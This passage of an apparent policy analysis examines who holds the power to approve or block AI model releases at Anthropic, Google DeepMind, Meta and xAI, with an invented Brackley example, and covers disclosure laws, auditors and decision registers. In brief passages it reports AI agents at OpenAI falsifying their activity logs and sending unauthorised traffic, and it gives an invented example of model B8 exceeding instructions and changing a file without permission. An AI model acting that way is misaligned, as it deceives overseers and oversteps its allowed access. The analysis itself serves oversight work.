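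The trust also influences decisions through its choice of trustees, and only Shah remains of the first five. The original group included Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher who has since joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Jason Matheny, the head of the research organisation RAND. The current trustees are stronger in economics, national security and physics. Mowshowitz thinks that the trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body". If so, drift among the trustees could make the trust less likely to question a release on technical grounds, even if its rights stayed the same.

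#### The board's safety and risk committee

The board has a safety and risk committee. Its members are Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to the Reuters report in KSL. The trust appointed Narasimhan, and loops infers that it appointed Liddell too. The committee is therefore probably the trust's closest link to decisions about particular models, and it includes no founders, who might have to review their own work.

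At least under the safety framework, the committee has less formal power than OpenAI's equivalent, which can delay a release. Even the special approvals are up to Anthropic's full board. Unless its own mandate gives it more power, the committee can question the executives and raise concerns with the other directors, but it can't delay a model's release. Narasimhan has spent years getting medicines through regulators, which may make him a demanding questioner, but two directors with other full-time commitments will still depend heavily on what the executives tell them.

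Executives have also kept influence over the board through Anthropic's nominating and governance committee. Nasdaq usually requires independent directors to handle nominations, but it exempts companies controlled by one holder or group. Anthropic has used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee. The trust doesn't have to accept the committee's suggestions for its own four board seats, but trustees with other careers may find it easiest to start from the company's list.

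#### The Responsible Scaling Officer

The chief executive and the officer make the final determination together, so the framework, read literally, lets either of them block a release. The officer's veto would be the fastest at Anthropic, because the officer sees the evidence before the directors do and needs nobody else's vote.

But the officer also works in a company that Amodei runs. If Amodei can replace the officer at will, the veto is no stronger than the one held by Brackley's head of safety. It would be much stronger if the board had to approve the removal, and stronger still if the safety and risk committee did. If Amodei wanted to release a model and the officer refused, the outcome would show how strong the veto is.

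Anthropic's public statements emphasize the chief executive. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that, on the day of the listing, Amodei promised that the company would pace training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary", and would not bend to business or political pressure. His decision later that month to postpone training suggests that he meant it, and is further evidence that the decision is his. Neither the promise nor the postponement shows whether a trustee, a director or the officer could have made him wait against his wishes.

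### What moved in 2026

| Right | At the start of 2026 | After the listing |
|---|---|---|
| Approve an ordinary release | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The same |
| Hear of that decision beforehand | Board and trust | Neither; they hear promptly afterwards |
| Approve a release justified by other developers' risks | No separate approval | Board and trust must both approve |
| Elect a majority of directors | Trust, which had not yet used the right in full | Trust |
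| Elect the remaining directors | Common stockholders for two seats, investors in preferred stock for one | Founders, if most of them agree |
| Decide general stockholder votes | No group with special voting power | Founders, if most of them agree |

The clearest transfer of power is in the last two rows. In 2023, Anthropic created a board seat for investors so that their views would be represented "into the future". The founders now decide who fills it. They took this power from other stockholders, not the trust, and did so openly, in a document anyone could compare with its earlier drafts.

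The two changes to the framework partly cancel out for the trust. It gained its majority on the board by using a right it already had, and lost that majority for a time after one resignation. If the founders and employees can now overrule the trust without the investors, its independence also now depends on a different group of people, which may matter more in the long run than either change to the framework.

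Other limits on the trust became more visible but were not new. The prospectus drew attention to the trust's lack of authority over management, which Anthropic had acknowledged in 2023. The company had also disclosed that year that a stockholder override existed. Someone who first learned of these limits in October 2026 might think Anthropic had just weakened its trustees, when it had mostly described the powers they already had.

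## When a parent company or product group takes over safety decisions

Anthropic had to describe its founders' new votes in a public prospectus, but when an AI developer is one unit of a larger company, the parent can take over the unit's safety decisions without publishing anything.

Suppose Halden, an invented software company, buys Brackley and leaves its safety panel in place with the same veto. As sole shareholder, Halden can replace Brackley's directors, so Brackley's board no longer has final authority. Halden has to tell its investors about serious risks, but it doesn't have to file an internal memo on who approves launches in one of its divisions. Most people will use Brackley's models through Halden's email and search products, which Halden's product groups launch under their own procedures. If the panel vetoes the public release of a new model, B7, its records would show a successful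 veto, but a product group might still build B7 into the email program because Halden's procedures don't require the panel's approval.

The parent company may also be more careful than the developer. Halden has a bigger reputation to lose than Brackley had, and its lawyers may stop releases that the panel would have approved. That would also be a transfer of control, and outsiders would find it just as hard to see.

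### Ben & Jerry's under Unilever

Few subsidiaries have had stronger written rights against a parent company than the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it agreed to a group of independent directors who chose their own successors and could override Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. Gioino recounts what followed, drawing on a paper by Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter.

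For two decades any tensions stayed private. In 2021 the directors announced, over Unilever's objections, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew the licence of the company that sold its ice cream in Israel. Counterboycotts and lawsuits followed, several US states sold pension fund holdings in Unilever, and Unilever's shares lost more than a fifth of their value in six months. In 2022 Unilever overrode the directors and gave the licensee permanent rights to sell Ben & Jerry's in Israel and the territories Israel controls.

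The directors' refusal to renew the licence held for only about a year. Unilever could deal with the licensee directly, so it didn't need to dismiss the directors or rewrite their powers. Someone comparing those written powers in 2021 and 2022 might have found no change. Both sides had some claim to the decision, because a licence is a commercial contract and refusing to renew this one was a political act. The launch date of an AI model is likewise both a business matter and a safety matter, and a parent that wants to overrule a safety panel can describe it as a business matter.

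Unilever later dismissed the brand's chief executive, David Stever. Ben & Jerry's alleged that Unilever did this because he had supported the brand's activism. Unilever had "informed the Independent Board" of the change, which falls short of asking for its consent. Unilever also spun off its ice cream businesses, so the board's directors could no longer impose costs on Unilever.

Fried and Reiter conclude that the directors achieved the opposite of what they wanted. That is fair for the licence, but the veto's effect during the twenty quiet years is harder to judge. Unilever may have avoided some decisions because it expected the directors to object, in which case the veto constrained Unilever until the directors used it. The public learned of the dispute because the directors announced their decision themselves. A safety panel inside an AI unit, whose members have signed confidentiality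 agreements, would probably not make such an announcement.

### Google DeepMind

DeepMind's founders wanted some independence from Google, which bought the company in 2014. One of their ideas was a legal structure used by nonprofit groups, because they thought no single company should control AI as powerful as the kind they were researching. According to Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021), which quotes the Wall Street Journal, DeepMind told its staff in April 2021 that Google had ended the talks after years of negotiation. Demis Hassabis, a cofounder, added that an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's research and its uses.

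DeepMind never had the independence it was asking for, so it lost nothing when its talks with Google ended. The planned ethics board looks more like a transfer of decision rights, because Google executives would have held a majority on a body that judged DeepMind's work. That depends, though, on who had judged the work before and whether the new board could block any of it.

In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Brain, an AI team in its research division, and put Hassabis in charge of the combined unit, Google DeepMind. Alba and Love (2023) described this as Google's latest move to keep from falling behind in AI. In a note to staff, published by Google DeepMind (2023), Hassabis wrote of a need to "simplify the way we make decisions". He announced a vice president of product and a new board to oversee research, but did not say who would approve releases.

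The merger could have shifted power toward Hassabis or toward Google headquarters. Hassabis gained a second large research group and presumably had more influence inside Google. But he also became responsible for models that Google's products needed, which gave him more reason to want them finished on time. His priorities could have changed without anyone at headquarters overruling him.

#### Who can stop a Gemini release?

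Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in April 2026, sets capability levels at which a model could contribute to serious harm. Google may release a model that has reached one of these levels only after an unnamed "appropriate governance function" accepts the remaining risk, which gives that function a veto. In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a member of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, criticises the framework for not specifying who can block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree.

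Google's *Progress Report* (2026) describes the launch reviews and a council that includes directors of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* page describes two of the unit's own councils. Google DeepMind (2025) named both, and a third council, in Version 2.0 of the framework.

| Body | Who runs it | Published role | Block or advise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch Review forum | Google DeepMind | Approves model releases | Can block |
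| Responsibility and Safety Council | Google DeepMind's chief operating officer and its vice president for responsibility | Evaluates projects and advises teams | Advises on projects; in 2025 it could also approve response plans |
| AGI Safety Council | Shane Legg, a DeepMind cofounder | Works with the council above on extreme risks | No stated power to block a release; in 2025 it could also approve response plans |
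| Trust & Compliance Council | Google | In 2025 it could approve response plans | Unclear now |
| AGI Futures Council | Google's senior managers and Alphabet directors | Makes recommendations to the board and management | Advises |
| Application launch forums | Google | Review products built on the models | Unclear |

The only forum with a stated power to approve models belongs to Google DeepMind, which is evidence against headquarters having taken over safety decisions. But Google's description of the forum omits who its members are and whether anyone can overrule it. If Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, can reverse its decisions, or if product executives hold most of its seats, the fact that it belongs to Google DeepMind is much weaker evidence.

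Google's framework stopped naming the three councils after Version 2.0. In that version, bodies "such as" these three would approve the response plan when a model crossed an alert threshold, an early warning that it might soon reach a dangerous level. Version 3.1 still calls for a plan but no longer requires anyone to approve it. The councils did not lose a veto over releases, because Version 2.0 had not given them one and did not name the body that judged the safety case before a general release.

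Gemini 3 Pro shows when this could matter. In tests of hacking skill, the model solved 11 of 12 hard challenges in one set but none of the 13 in a newer set from start to finish. These results crossed the alert threshold, but Google concluded that the model had not reached the dangerous level. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) uses "we" for the decision, as OpenAI does: "we deemed Gemini 3 Pro was acceptable for deployment". Under the framework, a model below every dangerous level counts as acceptable without a safety case. Whoever judged that Gemini 3 Pro was below that level therefore also determined that the framework's approval step didn't apply.

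The rules for internal use leave a similar gap. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* required approval before large-scale internal use of a model that could greatly speed up AI research. Version 3.1 requires it before "high-risk" internal use, such as automating that research or building security infrastructure. The new wording could cover a small but dangerous project that the old wording missed. But it is harder to check, because deciding what is high-risk takes more judgment than counting users from records. If a team makes that judgment about its own project, it can decide whether it needs permission.

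Product groups have the most freedom over safety decisions when they build an approved model into an application. Suppose the Launch Review forum approves a Gemini model, and the team behind Google's Chrome browser then lets it shop on people's behalf. The shopping feature goes through the application reviews, so the forum that accepted the model's risks might have no say over a feature that changes them. The application reviews may still be strict, and Google does require a person to confirm payments that its browser agent makes.

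### Meta's product reviews

At Meta, decisions about safety seem to have moved between groups within the company. For years, human reviewers checked new features on Instagram, WhatsApp and Facebook for privacy risks, harm to children and the spread of false content, and had to approve updates before they went out to billions of users. Allyn and Bond (2025) reported in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* that, according to internal documents, Meta would soon automate up to 90% of its risk assessments.

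Under the new system, a product team fills in a questionnaire and in most cases gets an "instant decision" from an AI system, which lists the risks it found and the requirements the team must meet. The team can launch once it has verified for itself that it meets them. People still review some projects, including those with new kinds of risk, but no longer by default, and the product team decides when to ask for a review.

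Meta replied that it was automating only "low-risk decisions", still used human expertise for "novel and complex issues", and audited the automated decisions. The documents only partly fit this reply, because they also showed Meta considering, though not necessarily adopting, automation for reviews of AI safety, risks to young people and violent content. Katie Harbath, who spent a decade on public policy at Facebook, thought automation could cut duplicated work if people oversaw it. Zvika Krieger, a former director of responsible innovation at Meta, pointed out that the company judges product teams partly on how fast they launch, and said that some earlier self-assessments had become box-checking exercises.

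#### Is this a transfer of control?

For the automated cases, the right to decide has mostly moved from assessors to product teams, which now approve much of their own work. An assessor may never see a feature she could have vetoed under the old system, and the product team can launch it once the team judges that the AI system's requirements have been met.

This doesn't fit the strict definition perfectly, because the evidence changed along with the decision-maker. A questionnaire filled in by the product team may contain less than an assessor would have learned by asking. The assessors would also keep some power if they wrote the AI system's requirements. A rule applied to every launch could even restrain product teams more than one busy reviewer did, if somebody checked that the teams were telling the truth.

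How much power moved depends on which reviews Meta automated, as well as on the 90% figure. Suppose Meta did 1,000 reviews a year and the assessors blocked or changed 50 of the projects. If the 900 automated reviews are a typical mix, about 45 of those interventions would disappear. If they are the low-risk ones, perhaps only 5 would. Meta in effect replied that the second case is closer to the truth. It could support this by publishing how often assessors had intervened in the kinds of project it automated.

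Meta's priorities were also changing. Shortly before employees heard about the new reviews, the company had ended its fact-checking programme and loosened its rules on hate speech, so its leaders might have approved riskier features under the old system too. Europe offers a partial comparison, because decisions about products and data in the European Union were to stay with Meta's headquarters in Ireland. If the Irish office held back a feature that Meta launched elsewhere, the choice of reviewer and stricter European law would both be plausible reasons.

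The documents were about changes to Meta's apps, so they don't establish who can stop a frontier model there. Meta has a separate Frontier AI Framework, one of twelve such policies in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Stelling and colleagues scored Meta on go/no-go decisions, but the score doesn't show who makes them. The app reviews aren't enough to infer that product teams now decide on frontier models too. That inference would be more reasonable if Meta went ahead with automating its AI safety reviews.

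### xAI inside SpaceX

In February 2026 Elon Musk announced that his AI company, xAI, would merge with his rocket company, SpaceX. Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Merger Poses Bigger Threat to OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) put their combined value at $1.25 trillion. xAI makes the chatbot Grok and had already bought Musk's social network, X.

The merger placed SpaceX above xAI, but Musk controls SpaceX too. According to its prospectus, he elects a majority of the board through his Class B shares, and he also elects the remaining directors as long as he holds most of the combined vote. SpaceX also planned to use Nasdaq's exemptions for controlled companies, as Anthropic did. Musk could presumably have stopped a Grok release in either January or March.

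The merger did change who has to account to investors for xAI's conduct. In its prospectus, SpaceX describes xAI as a subsidiary and warns of regulatory risk under the European Union's AI Act and new laws in California and New York (MLex, *SpaceX unit xAI faces intense regulatory scrutiny, says initial US S-1 filing*, 2026). The Jerusalem Post reports that SpaceX also warned it might lose access to some markets because of investigations into sexually abusive images made with xAI's tools. US securities law requires companies to disclose such risks when they sell shares to the public, so SpaceX had to disclose xAI's risks to its own prospective investors.

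They would have had little power to act on what they read. SOC Investment Group, which advises union-affiliated pension funds and owns no SpaceX stock, has warned that SpaceX's policies make its management harder to hold accountable, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions*. Suing may also be harder. Public records show that Musk was the majority shareholder of two Nevada companies set up in January for the merger, and The D&O Diary notes that Nevada law is comparatively friendly to management. The Nevada companies would matter only if important approvals went through them.

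xAI had published its safety policy, the Risk Management Framework, under its own name. After the merger, xAI is still the company that the prospectus describes as exposed to the AI laws, SpaceX answers to investors for the consequences, and Musk can overrule the managers of both. That is no transfer at the top. Lower down, one could have happened unseen. If an xAI safety manager could hold back a release in January and a SpaceX executive had taken over that power by March, the change would not have to appear in a prospectus.

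### Signs specific to parent companies

Inside a large company, an observer should find out who employs the reviewers. The leaders of Google DeepMind's two councils work for the AI unit, while the Trust & Compliance Council belongs to the wider company. If reviewers move from one to the other, the observer should check whether their new boss also wants the launch. If Halden moved Brackley's panel into its legal department, the panel would no longer depend on Brackley's head of research for its pay and might object more freely. If Halden moved it into the email division instead, the panel would be working for the people who were waiting for B7. The observer should also record the number of cases along with the number of reviewers, because a Meta assessor could keep her job, manager and title but receive a tenth as many cases.

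One can find out whose launch process applies by following a model from the end of training to the first user of each product and listing who had to approve each step. Suppose Halden put B6 into five products and the panel had to approve all five. Halden then puts B7 into ten products, but the panel approves only the model, and the product groups approve the products. The panel can still veto a model, but it no longer decides on any product. The list should include partners who run the model on their own servers, as Microsoft did when it tested Bing in India despite sharing a safety board with OpenAI.

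The company named in the published policy is a weaker sign of who makes safety decisions. The GovAI reviewer noticed that Version 3.1 of Google's framework refers to "Google", where earlier versions referred to "Google DeepMind". Headquarters may have taken charge of the policy. The change may also reflect new laws, if the legal duties fall on Google as a whole. The new wording could make the policy stronger, because a promise by Google DeepMind alone would not obviously bind the teams that run Search or Chrome.

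A new name on the policy is better evidence that control over safety decisions has changed if the right to amend the policy has moved too. Google sends each new version of its framework to "the appropriate corporate governance bodies" for review. If those bodies were DeepMind's councils in 2025 and are committees of Google executives now, the executives may be able to loosen the standard that the Launch Review forum applies. They could then get a model released without overruling the forum.

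## What outsiders can see, and what only insiders can see

If a committee of Google executives has taken over the company's safety framework, the committee's members know, but outsiders can only compare the wording of two versions of the framework. People disagree about how much this gap in knowledge matters.

California's 2025 law on advanced AI, SB 53, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk, and describes public information-sharing as a key instrument of transparency. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the law in full. The case for this approach is that a company can't easily hide a new decision-maker for long, because its policies, appointments and releases will become inconsistent with each other.

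Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) are more pessimistic in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, at least about models that a company uses only internally. They argue that nobody can confidently work out from public evidence how a company uses such models or how risky they are. If they are right, working out who approved the use should be even harder.

Public records reveal changes among owners and directors fairly well, because company law requires much of this to be disclosed, as it did with the founders' votes in Anthropic's prospectus. They reveal very little about changes below the chief executive, because no outsider has a right to read the email in which a chief executive delegates a decision.

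### Records inside the company

A sign-off log lists who approved each release and when. A new name is the obvious sign of a change, but the time of approval matters too. If Brackley's panel approved a model at 4 p.m. and customers had been using it since noon, the approval was a formality.

Meeting records help show where people really make decisions. If the minutes of the launch meeting begin with the launch date already fixed, someone fixed it earlier, and the next step is to find out who took part in that decision.

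Drafts of a risk report can show who makes the final decision on how the evidence is described. Suppose Brackley's testers write that a model "could seriously help" an attacker, but the wording in the final report is "could give some help". The file's history will show who changed the sentence. An executive may have a legitimate reason for the edit, since testers sometimes overstate their results. It is more useful to know whether the testers saw the new wording and whether they could have blocked it.

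System permissions show who can open access to a model or shut it down. Rosenbacke and colleagues distinguish technical control, which is whether anyone can stop a system, from institutional control, which is whether someone has the information, authority, independence and time to decide to stop it. If only the product group's accounts can switch a model off, a safety panel's veto works only as long as the product group obeys it.

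Some of those accounts may belong to AI agents. Rosenbacke and colleagues want every agent to have a named owner, a one-line purpose, only the permissions that purpose needs, an expiry date, and a log written by a separate system. In July 2026, agents under evaluation at OpenAI falsified their own activity logs, so an investigator can't assume that a log is accurate just because no person has edited it.

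Replies to objections are probably the most informative record. A written reason that addresses the objection suggests that the decision-maker needed to persuade someone, or at least wanted a defence for later. If several objections in a row got no reply, the people who made them may have lost their influence over decisions.

People who can see these records may not understand them. OpenAI's engineers saw some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May but did not grasp its wider significance until an audit in July. A shift in decision rights could go unnoticed in the same way if each employee sees only one sign of it, such as a missing invitation or an unanswered memo. Employees can also think decision rights have moved when they haven't. Someone who no longer attends the launch meeting may conclude that the safety team has lost its place, when her manager has started going instead.

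### Comparing two launches

Suppose an employee at Brackley suspects that control over releases moved in January. She can compare a launch before January with one after. The two launches should have been judged against the same written standard and have test results as similar as possible. She should choose them before she reads how the objections turned out, or she will be drawn to the pair that confirms her suspicion.

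B4 and B5 are a good pair because testers got past the safeguards in 8% of attempts on each. She lines up the records by days before the planned launch.

| Record | B4, last year | B5, this year |
|---|---|---|
| Written standard | Safeguards must be "adequate" | The same |
| Test results reach the panel | 7 days before | 7 days before |
| Panel objects | 5 days before | 5 days before |
| Reply | Launch moved by six weeks while engineers improve the safeguards | "Noted. We are keeping the date." |
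| Who replied | Product group | Head of research |
| Who approved the release | Panel's chair | Head of research |
| Who opened access | Release engineer, once the chair had approved | The same engineer, on the head of research's instruction |

The evidence, the standard and the objection match, so they can't explain why B5 went out on time. The difference is whose approval the engineer waited for, which points to a transfer. If the panel hadn't objected, or if the log had no entry for B5, she would have to consider drift or scope loss instead.

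She should then look for a document from January that gave the head of research this power. Finding one would nearly settle the matter. Without one, he may have overstepped once, and she should look at how others reacted. A reprimand from the chief executive would suggest that the panel still has its veto. She should also ask the panel's chair what happened, because the chair may have withdrawn the objection in a phone call that left no record.

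How she gets these records matters. OpenAI said that the three safety employees it fired in October had violated its policies on sensitive company information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whoever is right, an employee who searches files she has no permission to read gives her employer a reason to dismiss her, and the dispute will then be about her conduct instead of the release.

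### What companies must disclose

Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act expressly requires a company to announce that someone new decides on releases, but each may require it indirectly, depending on how the company has worded its own policy.

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the company reviews its risk assessments when deciding to release a model or use it extensively internally, and the internal governance that makes sure the company follows its own procedures. If the company makes a "material modification" to the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification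 within 30 days.

The developer must also publish a report with each new model, summarising the risk assessments and how far outside evaluators took part. The law does not require either document to name the person who approved the release.

The RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), has the same ten topics and the same 30-day rule, though companies must describe their practices "in detail". Developers must also file a disclosure statement giving their names, offices, major owners and three contact people. A privately held company must list everyone who owns 5% or more, but a publicly traded one lists only those who own at least half. The company must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially. A change of contact person might therefore require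 a new filing, but a change in who has the final say over releases would not.

Suppose Brackley is large enough for both laws to apply. Whether it must publish a change depends on its framework.

| Brackley's framework | What changes | Must Brackley publish it? |
|---|---|---|
| The chief executive decides | Brackley rewrites it to say that the head of research decides | Probably, if the change counts as material |
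| "The chief executive or a delegate" decides | The chief executive delegates by email | Probably not, because the text is still accurate |
| An "appropriate governance function" decides | Different people now make up that function | Probably not, for the same reason |
| The safety panel can veto a release | The head of research overrules the panel | There is no new text to publish, but Brackley has broken its own framework |

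OpenAI's framework refers to a delegate and Google's to a governance function, so both companies could probably give the decision to someone else without publishing anything. Both laws also forbid materially misleading statements about how a company follows its framework, and New York's penalty rises to $3 million for repeat violations. But these rules give a company a reason to be vague about who decides, because if it names its decision-maker, it has to report a change and can be caught breaking its word.

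State officials will see somewhat more than the public. Large developers must send California a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, and New York will require the same. These summaries are exempt from public records requests. They concern how dangerous the models are, so officials may not learn who approved the models' use. Companies may redact published documents to protect trade secrets or security. They must keep the full versions for five years, and an investigator could compare those later.

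New York could close much of the gap without a new law, because the RAISE Act lets the state office that administers it consider additional reporting or publication requirements. The office could ask each developer to name the person or body that approves releases and report any change within 30 days. The existing rules may also improve companies' internal records. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) advises developers to assign an owner to each commitment and keep evidence of how assessments informed decisions, which an investigator would want.

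The European Union's approach comes closer to the subject because the safety chapter of its *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), includes a commitment about allocating responsibility for systemic risk, roughly the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. But a developer can allocate responsibility without telling the public when it moves. The code is also voluntary, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), since a developer may show in other ways that it complies with the EU's AI Act. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has had the power to request information under the Act's rules for general-purpose AI models. An official who suspected a transfer of decision rights could use that power, but the public might never see the reply.

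### Whistleblowers and courts

SB 53 gives special protection to "covered employees", the people responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a covered colleague with the authority to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company poses a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that it has violated the law.

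A transfer of control isn't automatically either of these, but the law requires a company to comply with its own framework, so an employee can report a transfer that contradicts it. If the framework gives the decision to the chief executive and a product manager is making it without authority, the employee has a violation to report. She probably doesn't have one if the framework gives the decision to an unnamed function.

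SB 53's definition of a covered employee leaves out some useful witnesses. An engineer who maintains Brackley's servers might see that a model went live before anyone had approved it, but assessing risk isn't part of her job. She would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place. SB 53 also doesn't list journalists or outside evaluators as recipients of protected reports, so it would not obviously protect an employee who took the same concern to an evaluator.

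Covered employees get fairly strong protection. If an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and share its reports every quarter with officers and directors, except any accused in a report. The exception matters because the person who has gained control of releases may well be an officer. New York's law has no comparable protections (Future of Privacy Forum, *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart*, 2026).

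The public won't learn much directly from these reports. The attorney general is due to begin publishing annual summaries in 2027, but these will anonymise and combine the reports, so they are unlikely to show that control moved at a particular company.

A lawsuit can reveal much more, as the testimony about OpenAI's board did. But that testimony followed the events by about two years or more, and only because Elon Musk had the money and the motive to sue. Attorneys general can also obtain commitments without a trial. Not For Private Gain (2026) counts 20 concessions in the agreements that allowed OpenAI to restructure, including a requirement that directors consider only the company's mission when they make safety and security decisions. That requirement doesn't by itself determine which decisions reach the directors.

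### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic with the same access as an employee, and Sam Altman promised the same at OpenAI. An evaluator with that access could compare two launches as Brackley's employee did. Neither company is known to have given evaluators that much access yet.

OpenAI signed agreements for limited pilots with four outside organisations on November 16. Apollo Research will have six people inside the company for four months, studying whether models could work against their developers unnoticed. METR is examining misbehaviour in one large training run, Goodfire is studying the internal workings of models, and Transluce has six weeks to assess the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. Detecting a transfer of decision rights would require checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments,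 and Mowshowitz objects that none of the four is doing this.

Even if Apollo's staff heard about a transfer of decision rights, they might not be able to report it. They can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. They can say that OpenAI declined to confirm something, which could be revealing. But much of the evidence about who really decides comes from conversations, so the rule would affect that evidence more than test results.

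The most relevant work is another assessment of about eight weeks that OpenAI and Transluce intend to carry out in early 2027. It would include information on how test results inform decisions to release models. If Transluce can see who received the results and who made the decision, it would be observing decision rights directly. If it gets only a general description of the process, it may learn little beyond what is in the published framework.

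Anthropic has chosen the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly and that the two have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. In October, Anthropic was still working out what the evaluators could see and how they would report it.

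The companies and the evaluators have also disagreed about publication. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that, as late as October 5, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic says that evaluators it has worked with before control their own conclusions and what they publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports from new firms. Faculty is presumably one of these new firms. OpenAI says it wants to redact confidential information, not approve whole reports.

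One measure discussed was having company staff watch the evaluators work. This might protect trade secrets, but few employees would describe how an executive overruled them if a colleague were listening. The evaluators can't easily refuse such terms, because the companies choose them and control their access. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) calls this a "lopsided power dynamic".

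### The auditors due by December 31

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire external auditors by December 31, 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The agreement implements the White House accord of September 29. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes the accord's four layers: controls on the models, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work, and an independent board committee that receives the reports. The accord has no legal force, although President Trump called it "morally binding", as Eastland reports in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*.

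The controls mostly concern what the models can do, such as helping with a cyberattack or entering a computer system without permission. The accord doesn't specifically task the auditor with establishing who can stop a release. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it also sets no common method of testing. The companies' minimum standards for their own controls aren't due until January 31, 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring the auditors.

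Those standards could still bring decision rights into the audit. Suppose Brackley's standards say that no model is released without the safety panel's approval. An auditor could test this by picking ten releases and checking that each had the approval before release, much as a financial auditor checks that payments were approved. If the standards mention only software that monitors models, the auditor would have no reason to look at approvals.

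State law may soon let outside auditors check who approves a release. Illinois will require independent safety compliance audits from the start of 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). If a developer's framework says who must approve a release, an auditor checking compliance with it will probably have to check who did. California has created rules for AI auditors but doesn't require developers to hire one, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026).

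*Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (Random Lengths News, 2026) reports that Governor Newsom has asked experts to consider going further, including by stationing verifiers inside AI companies to check safety filings and requiring an emergency "kill switch" for the most advanced models. The verifiers would regularly confirm that the switch works. A company would still need to decide who may use the switch and whether anyone can order that person not to.

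### A governance map and a decision register

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose two documents that a company could begin publishing without waiting for a new law or for its competitors.

The *governance map* lists, for each important power, who holds it, who can override that person, and which body must hear about an override. These powers are starting a training run above a stated size, releasing a model above a stated capability level, and letting AI agents operate outside a closed test environment. A map with names and dates shows who is supposed to decide, and comparing it with a later one shows whether that has changed, so a company should keep the old versions available.

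The *decision register* is a record of individual decisions. The company writes each entry before the decision takes effect and completes it afterwards. The entry records who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision and what they said, who decided, whether the company could still stop or undo the decision, and what happened next. An independent supervisor would read the whole entry and the public would read a summary. In this invented entry, Brackley lets its own staff use a new model, B8, to write software.

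| Field | Full entry | Public summary |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Staff may use B8 to write software from May 4; entry written May 1 | The same |
| Evidence | Owen Pask's evaluation team: B8 exceeded its instructions in 3 of 200 tasks | Withheld until August 1 for security reasons |
| Challenge | Marta Lind, security engineer, asked for two more weeks to improve monitoring; overridden, because the existing monitor had caught all three cases | Challenged; overridden by Ruth Dunmore |
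| Decision-maker | Ruth Dunmore, head of research, under a delegation from the chief executive dated January 12 | Ruth Dunmore, head of research |
| Stop or undo | Brackley can withdraw access within an hour, but would have to review the software B8 has already written | Not included |
| Afterwards | B8 changed a file without permission on June 2; access withdrawn for four days | One incident; access withdrawn for four days |

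The summary withholds Lind's name so that she can object without suffering for it, but it names Dunmore because she overrode a warning. The delegation of January 12 is the most useful detail for detecting a transfer of decision rights, but the proposal's five stages don't require it. Without it, someone reading the entry couldn't tell whether Dunmore had held this power for years or had just received it. The governance map could supply the date, if Brackley kept the map current. Recording the source of the decision-maker's authority in every entry and in the public summary would be safer.

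### Secrecy, lawsuits and records written to look good

The names and dates in these documents reveal very little about how to build a model, and Rosenbacke and colleagues designed the public versions to leave out technical capabilities. Companies may still object that the documents would reveal secrets. Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that a map also shows whom to pressure and that a decision record may describe a weakness, so they give the evidence only to an independent supervisor with a place inside each company and the power to stop certain actions. No such supervisor exists yet. Until one does, a board's safety committee could keep the full entries, although its members may have taken part in some of the decisions.

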